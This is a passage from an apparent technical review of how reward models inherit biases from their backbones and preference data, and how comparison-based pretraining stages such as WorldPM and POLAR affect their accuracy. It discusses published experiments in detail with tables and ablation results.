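The GRM did best, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. The model with a frozen backbone gained nothing from ten times as much data. Preference training therefore has to change the hidden states to work well, but it works better when the change is limited.

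Preserving what the backbone learned could also preserve its biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports a striking gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based GRM that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs, six times as many as it took to reduce the gap in the paper's own models. But nobody trained ordinary reward models on the same pairs, so the gap could be due to the method, the data or the training settings.

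The first example, of "love" and "freedom", also came from two of Yang and colleagues' GRMs, and three of the ten reward models in the main comparison are GRMs. If the method does preserve the backbone's leanings, these models may make the backbone's effect look larger than it is in ordinary reward models.

### A bias that the preference data decided

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tests for a different kind of bias, and its results seem to point the other way. The experiment put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of otherwise identical responses. A reward model that judged only the content should have no consistent preference between the two versions.

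Researchers trained reward models from seven backbones, ranging from the 350-million-parameter OPT to Llama 2 13B, on questions and answers from a legal advice forum on Reddit, using users' votes as labels. All seven models showed strong preferences. The one built on Llama 2 7B chose the response starting with "I am a woman." over the same response without that sentence 98.8% of the time. Adding that sentence to the start of the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points.

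To find the source of the reward models' preferences, Kumar, He and colleagues asked the backbones, before any preference training, which response was better. Each backbone had its own preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon 7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models all preferred "woman" to "man" and tended to prefer "black" to the other groups.

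Training on another dataset changed the direction of the bias. The order of preference was broadly the same for all the backbones within each dataset, although the results for race were less consistent:

| Preference data | Gender statements, most preferred first | Race statements, most preferred first |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit advice, labelled by votes | Woman; then man or no statement | Black, Hispanic, white, no statement |
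| Anthropic's chat data, written by models | No statement; then woman, with man level or lower | No statement and white about level, then Hispanic, then Black |

All the responses in the chat data came from language models, which rarely introduce themselves as a man or a woman, so a response that did may have looked out of place. The same backbones learned opposite preferences from different labels, which is causal evidence that the preference data controlled the direction of the bias.

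Changing the preference data could also make reward models less sensitive to statements placed before the responses. The researchers made three copies of each training pair and put randomly chosen statements in front of the responses, leaving the labels unchanged, so the statements carried no information about which response was better. A reward model trained from Llama 2 7B on this data lost much less accuracy when tested with misleading statements, and it did about as well as before on ordinary pairs. Training with statements about race also gave some protection against statements about gender.

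### Whether the two findings conflict

In both sets of experiments, training on shared preferences made reward models from different backbones more alike, but the conclusions differ on how far this goes. Kumar, He and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the preference data, while the work on agency and communion concludes that a substantial part of the backbone's leaning remains after this training.

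The content of the examples is a better explanation for the difference than the amount of data. The amount can't explain it, because each Reddit forum supplied about 10,000 examples, far fewer than the 77,000 Skywork pairs that failed to close the gap between Llama and Gemma. People on Reddit often mention who they are before giving advice, so votes on their comments may carry information about such statements. Hardly any preference pairs, however, include a prompt for the greatest thing ever in one word. A reward model has to score answers to that prompt by extending what it learned from other pairs, and the backbone's representation determines how it does so.

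On this reading, a backbone's leaning lasts longest on questions the preference data barely covers. One could test this directly by adding different numbers of pairs about independence and family to one preference set and measuring how many are needed to close the gap.

The prefix experiment mostly measures which statement a reward model prefers, so it can miss differences in how strong that preference is. On the legal advice data, the average strength of the gender preferences ranged from 0.36 for Falcon 7B to 0.48 for Flan-T5-Large, on a scale that ends at 0.5, so some differences between backbones remained after training. The figures from before and after training also come from different tests. Before training, the backbones had to answer in words, whereas the reward models give scores. Some of the variation before training may therefore reflect how each backbone handled the question.

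Evidence from policies somewhat supports the idea of a lasting leaning. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models scenes in which a speaker has to comment on something like a friend's disappointing cake. From the models' choices among phrases such as "not amazing", they estimated how much weight each model put on telling the truth, being kind, and the impression the speaker makes.

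In one study, researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets with two algorithms, for eight combinations. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did throughout. Changing the dataset shifted both models but did not make them converge, except on a measure of how honest or kind the speaker wants to seem, which ended up at about the same value in all four PPO runs. Those runs all used the same reward model, whose scores may have made the policies converge.

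The result for Qwen seems to conflict with the token searches. Qwen favoured communion words more than Llama did as a reward model, but as a policy it put more weight on information and, in general, slightly less on kindness. Both results may be right, since the two studies used Qwen models of different sizes and very different tasks. But a preference for the word "friends" as an answer evidently doesn't predict well how tactful a model will be, and it would be rash to describe Qwen as having one consistent set of values.

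### A preference for the backbone's own text

A reward model may also inherit a taste in writing from its backbone. To test whether reward models favour answers from their own backbones, Malik and colleagues had them score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Some of the eight wrote better answers than others, so a high ranking alone wouldn't show this preference. The researchers therefore compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. If Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's answers higher than Llama-based ones do, the quality of those answers can't explain the difference.

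Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen all slightly favoured text from their own backbone or its close relatives. The effect was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers compared only reward models trained on the same preference data. The preference data also had an effect, since reward models trained on the Tulu preferences, which include answers written by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's text higher than those trained on the Skywork preferences did.

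At least part of a reward model's preference for its own backbone's text must come from post-training. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu and Llama Instruct models come from the same pretrained weights, yet reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's text higher than those built on Llama Instruct did. A reward model could plausibly favour text to which its backbone assigns high probability, whichever stage of training caused that, but the experiment doesn't test this.

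The bias matters most when a reward model chooses among answers from several language models, for example to filter training data. Even a slight bias would then favour one model's style across thousands of choices. In best-of-N sampling, all the candidates come from one policy, so a bias towards that policy's general style would affect their scores about equally. It is unclear whether this bias is related to the advantage that Malik and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning when the reward model and policy shared a lineage.

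### From a leaning to its source

Almost all the evidence on agency and communion comes from one-word answers. Such answers make an exhaustive search possible, but people rarely use a reward model to score them. Some of the top-scoring tokens are also plainly not values. After training on the Skywork data, the Qwen-based model gave one of its five highest scores on the "greatest thing ever" question to "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word found in software licences.

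Christian and colleagues searched for longer high-scoring answers by starting from a piece of text and repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. The results again featured words such as "love" and "life". But they describe running this search on a Gemma-based reward model, so it does not compare backbones. A more realistic test would have reward models built on different backbones score pairs of full answers to the same personal question. The answers in each pair would be matched for length and quality, with one stressing independence and the other relationships.

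The training method may have helped the leanings persist. The controlled runs used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the backbone's weights. Updating all the weights might close the gap with fewer pairs. LoRA is probably not the whole explanation, because the leaning also appeared in the ten public reward models from five developers.

No one has traced any of these leanings to particular documents. Without access to the three families' corpora, researchers can't count how often each corpus contains praise of freedom or love. Llama's leaning might come from the mix of web pages and books, from a filter that favoured certain kinds of writing, or from conversations added late in pretraining. Feng and colleagues' work on partisan text suggests a way to test such explanations. Researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a backbone on text about individual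 achievement and another on text about family and friendship. They could then train a reward model from each copy on the same preference pairs and repeat the token search.

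## Pretraining a reward model on comparisons before human labels

Human preference labels are expensive, and a set of 80,000 pairs has few examples of any one quality. But the internet already contains millions of cheap comparisons, such as votes on forum answers. Several teams have added a stage between ordinary pretraining and preference tuning that trains the model to compare texts from a large, automatically built dataset. Most trained the same backbone with and without this stage, which gives causal evidence about its effect. These experiments are less informative about ordinary pretraining corpora, because the added stage comes after ordinary pretraining and usually has a different objective.

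### Votes and edits as cheap labels

The idea comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Working at Anthropic, they called it preference model pre-training, "preference model" being another name for a reward model. They built pairs from three public sources:

| Source | Training pairs | Text treated as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | Answer with more upvotes, with a bonus if the asker accepted it |
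| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | Section after an editor undid suspected vandalism |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | Comment with more upvotes |

Askell and colleagues put a label in front of each text and trained the model to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B", where A is the better text and B the worse one. Compared with the simplest objective, scoring A above B, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 points with 500 labelled pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suspect that a model trained on the simplest objective learns a detailed ranking that it then has to unlearn. In a test with arbitrary symbols, pretraining on a sufficiently scrambled version of the correct order was worse than no pretraining.

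They tested this pretraining stage on seven datasets, covering summaries, common-sense completions and ethics, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. With 500 labelled pairs, it clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less. Pretraining on comparisons could therefore replace some human labels, especially when few are available.

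A further ablation separated the effect of the votes from the effect of the text. The full objective added two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{compare}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The second loss trains the model to predict the better text of each pair, token by token. Using this loss alone worked about as well as skipping the stage, as expected, since the original pretraining corpus already included Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. Using the comparison loss alone helped when labels were very scarce, but with more labels it did worse than skipping the stage. Combining the two losses worked best. Askell and colleagues think that the model learns trivial features, such as length, from the comparison loss alone, and that predicting text counteracts this. Yang and colleagues use a similar combination to train reward models that keep their ability to write.

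### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, scaled the idea up at Alibaba and Fudan University. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, about 30 billion tokens in all. The models made one pass through the data with the Bradley–Terry loss. The team tracked the loss on three kinds of test as training went on:

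| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Result with more training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject planted errors and polished answers that miss the point | Steady improvement at every size |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in code, mathematics, science and instruction following | 1.5B improved on none, 7B on some, 72B on all |
| Subjective | Match the choices of Chatbot Arena users, paid annotators or GPT-4 | No steady improvement at any size |

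The 7-billion-parameter model got worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved. Both trained on the same comparisons, so the difference must come from the backbones. The larger one may have stored more science in pretraining or been able to learn more from the same pairs, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The team then fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on ordinary preference labels, with and without the forum stage. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy, adjusted for length and formatting. The smaller label set is HelpSteer2, and the larger is RLHFlow, an open collection.

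| Test | 7,000 labels, no forum stage | 7,000 labels, forum stage | 800,000 labels, no forum stage | 800,000 labels, forum stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs | 70.5 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 69.9 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Academic exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 70.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.7 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| Polished but wrong answers | 83.1 | 89.8 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
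| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 64.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

With 7,000 labels, the forum stage produced about three-quarters of the improvement that 800,000 labels did in mathematics, but only about 40% on GPQA. The two label sets differ in more than size, so these fractions are rough. They fit the pattern in earlier sections, in which reward models learn skills more easily than facts from comparisons. With 800,000 labels, the stage still helped in mathematics but added little elsewhere.

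Alibaba also used reinforcement learning to train one policy with each kind of reward model. The policy trained with the forum-stage reward model scored higher on all eight benchmarks. It led by 7.9 points on code and 4.6 on creative writing, but five of the benchmarks, including these two, are internal to Alibaba.

### What forum votes reward

Votes record the tastes of the people who use a forum, and forums differ. Before choosing Stack Exchange, Wang, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources:

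| Source of votes | Chatbot Arena users' choices | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

Quora's low score seems to come more from its votes than from its text. When the team kept only the Quora pairs where an existing reward model agreed with the voters, the RewardBench score rose from 69.0 to 85.4. The same filter raised Stack Exchange's score by only half a point, probably because stricter moderation makes its votes more reliable.

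The team also trained models on the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter would discard. These models scored 16% to 20% on RewardBench, so reversing their choices would have given 80% to 84%. This result can't confirm Wang, Lin and colleagues' view that such pairs record genuine human preferences rather than noise. Even if every vote were random, the filter would still separate pairs that match the existing reward model's judgement from pairs that contradict it, and training on the contradicting pairs would still teach the opposite of that judgement.

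Length is the easiest bias to measure. Longer answers on Stack Exchange tend to get somewhat more votes. Early in training, the reward model ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly when the winner was the longer answer, but only 57% when it was the shorter. Accuracy on pairs with shorter winners then rose slowly, while accuracy on the others held steady. This is another case of shortcut learning, which a large number of exceptions gradually corrected. The reward model's weakening preference for long answers may also explain part of the flat result on subjective tests, since some of those judges like long answers.

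Other voter preferences are harder to remove. In one training pair, the question is how to get a LaTeX package to recognise new C++ keywords. The winning answer, with 14 votes, suggests editing a file in the underlying software and explains the drawbacks. The losing answer, with 4 votes, suggests in one sentence that the user write a separate add-on, which may well be the cleaner solution. Votes also depend on timing, because early answers have longer to collect them, and the scoring rules in both papers don't adjust for this.

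People on Stack Exchange rarely have to decide whether to refuse a request, so their votes contain little information about which requests an assistant should refuse. Late in training, WorldPM's loss rose on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which the team interprets as growing caution. Votes can also carry social preferences. In the experiment by Kumar, He and colleagues, reward models trained on votes from a Reddit legal forum learned to prefer answers that began "I am a woman." Running the same test on WorldPM would show whether Stack Exchange votes have a similar effect.

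### Learning to tell policies apart

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* dispenses with votes. Its method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model. For each prompt *x*, usually the opening of a document, one randomly chosen model writes two continuations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and another writes *b*. The reward model reads *a*₁ as a reference and learns to give *a*₂ a higher score than *b*:

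$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

Here σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley–Terry formula. No one has to label the data, so it can grow as far as computing power allows. The team used 184 language models, including 78 checkpoints from a single training run, and generated 3.6 trillion tokens.

That is about 120 times as much text as WorldPM used, and nearly as much as the 4 trillion tokens on which the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2.5 backbone had originally trained. The stage took 912 GPUs about a week. A second stage taught the model human preferences from 150,000 prompts, each with three responses ranked by people. The best response served as the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst. This stage took 16 GPUs about half an hour.

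The first stage trains the reward model to favor agreement with the reference, whether or not the reference is true. Suppose one language model always writes that the village hall opened in 1889, which is wrong, and another always writes 1887, which is right. The loss rewards 1889 if the first model wrote the reference and 1887 if the second did. The reward model's scores can therefore be only as accurate as the reference.

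The model may also recognise authorship from cues unrelated to content, such as vocabulary, formatting or repetition. The team shortened repetitive passages but deliberately left signs of the repetition. Askell and colleagues had met a related problem in 2021, when they replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model. The change helped most on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which language models wrote all the wrong answers. A model can score higher on such a test by detecting machine-written text, without improving at common sense.

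POLAR's loss falls predictably as the model grows, by about 9% for each tenfold increase in parameters, according to the team's formula. But this loss measures how well POLAR tells language models apart, which may improve without an equal improvement in how well it judges answers.

### Separating pretraining from references

Unlike an ordinary reward model, POLAR has extra pretraining and uses a reference response when scoring. The paper's ablation removes the pretraining first, then the reference as well. In the test, the reward model is given the best response to a prompt as its reference and has to rank the second-best above the third. The model without a reference has to rank the same two responses without it. The table gives the accuracy of the model with neither, then the change in points from adding references, and then the further change from adding pretraining.

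| Task | 1.8B: neither | 1.8B: references | 1.8B: pretraining | 7B: neither | 7B: references | 7B: pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 63.8 | +10.1 | +0.3 | 74.0 | +4.4 | −0.7 |
| Language-processing tasks | 65.4 | +4.5 | −1.4 | 70.9 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Multilingual | 56.0 | +28.6 | −3.8 | 72.0 | +12.0 | −4.0 |
| Chat | 65.5 | +5.1 | +4.5 | 63.8 | +8.0 | +7.3 |
| Brainstorming | 67.9 | +4.4 | +2.5 | 76.1 | +3.8 | −7.6 |
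| Role playing | 70.6 | −10.3 | +10.3 | 63.2 | +7.4 | −2.9 |
| Science and engineering | 59.5 | +15.5 | +4.8 | 54.8 | +22.6 | +3.6 |
| Instruction following | 50.0 | +26.9 | −3.8 | 61.5 | 0.0 | +3.9 |
| Question answering | 54.9 | +18.3 | +7.1 | 64.8 | +11.3 | +4.2 |
| Creative writing | 57.9 | +23.7 | +3.9 | 65.8 | +21.0 | −1.3 |
| Coding | 54.0 | +3.9 | +7.9 | 59.2 | +5.3 | +3.9 |
| Reasoning | 46.2 | +22.9 | +0.1 | 46.2 | +30.7 | −7.7 |
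| Average | 63.3 | +9.3 | +1.4 | 70.8 | +5.7 | −0.2 |

References account for most of the gain. On average, they raised the smaller model's score by 9.3 points and the larger model's by 5.7, while the extra pretraining raised the smaller model's by 1.4 and lowered the larger model's by 0.2. The paper's abstract compares POLAR's 81.0% on science and engineering with 54.8% for earlier reward models, but the version without the extra pretraining already reached 77.4%.

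Pretraining helped at both model sizes in chat, science and engineering, question answering, and coding. Some categories are very small, though. The reasoning scores match whole numbers of correct pairs out of 13, so the larger model's apparent drop there probably comes from a single pair.

Pretraining mattered more in reinforcement learning. The team used each reward model to train InternLM3 8B, which had averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks beforehand:

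| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pretraining nor references | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| References only | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| References and pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Here pretraining added 3.2 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger, more than references did. Exposure to text from 184 models may have prepared the reward model for the unfamiliar answers a policy writes during training. With the larger reward model, pretraining added 6.2 points on general chat benchmarks and 5.0 on instruction following, but only 0.4 on knowledge. The ablation covers only one policy, from the same family as POLAR's backbone. It also lacks a control in which the backbone gets 3.6 trillion more tokens of ordinary next-token training, so some of the benefit may come from more training alone.

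The references in these runs came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so POLAR partly rewards resemblance to them. In one example, the reference states that "strawberry" has three r's. POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model gave −1.3 to a short correct rewording and −9.9 to a short wrong answer. It gave −6.5 to a correct answer that also counted the letters one by one, although some users would prefer that answer. Imitation doesn't fully explain the policy's results in these runs, because fine-tuning the policy directly on the same references left its average at 56.4.

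### Later versions and outside tests

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first train the model without comparisons. They ignore the labels on pairs of responses and train it to write both responses to a prompt. The model then learns from labelled pairs to answer "A" or "B". With Llama 3.1 8B and 400,000 pairs, this scored 85.1 on RewardBench, compared with 80.0 for a similar generative reward model without the first stage. The full method also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain in the loss. Smoothing without the first stage raised the score only to 80.7, but the team found smoothing critical to the full method, so the gain may depend on combining the two.

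In one ablation, they varied the subject matter of 100,000 unlabelled pairs, then trained each model on the same 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. Accuracy was 67.4% when they removed summaries from the unlabelled text, 71.6% with a general mixture and 74.7% with summaries only. The preference labels stayed the same, so this is rare causal evidence that the composition of earlier training text affects a reward model. But the text came in a short, late stage and closely resembled the test, so the same change to an ordinary pretraining corpus would probably matter less.

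*GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) extends this line of work by having a reward model label new pairs and then train on those labels, to teach it to reason about its verdicts. The labels can help the model apply a skill it already has to more cases, but they can't correct its factual errors. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) still uses forum votes, in this case on Reddit stories, but as a standard for judging creative writing rather than to prepare a model for training on other labels.

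WorldPM replicates Askell and colleagues' main finding at a different company, with newer backbones and far more data. It used only the comparison loss, which had transferred poorly in 2021. The WorldPM reward model also did best in the POLAR paper's PPO comparison, described earlier, but it was by far the largest of the five tested, so that result is weak evidence that the forum stage itself helped.

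### New knowledge or easier reading

An extra stage of training on comparisons could help by teaching the backbone something it lacked or by making existing features easier for the reward head to use. For forum votes, most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Askell and colleagues gained almost nothing from training on the forum text without the comparisons. In WorldPM's tests, votes on mathematics questions alone produced nearly the same RewardBench score as votes on every subject. A mathematics forum can't have taught Qwen much about safety or everyday chat, so the backbone must already have represented most of what RewardBench's pairs on those subjects require.

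The question is more open for POLAR. Its 3.6 trillion tokens include text from models with about ten times as many parameters as its own backbone, and the reward model might have learned facts from that text where they helped it match one answer to another. That could explain its gains of 7.1 and 4.2 points in question answering, but so could the reward model just getting better at comparing an answer with its reference.

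Researchers could test this with Olmo 3, whose pretraining corpus is public. They would choose one set of facts that appears only in the comparison texts and a second set that appears only in the corpus. Before and after the extra stage, they would fit a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones and measure the reward model's accuracy without references. If the stage adds knowledge, the probe should improve on the first set. If it only makes existing knowledge easier for the reward model to use, the reward model should improve on the second set while the probe, already accurate there, hardly changes. Training a copy of the model to predict the same texts without comparing them would show how much of any new knowledge came from the text alone.
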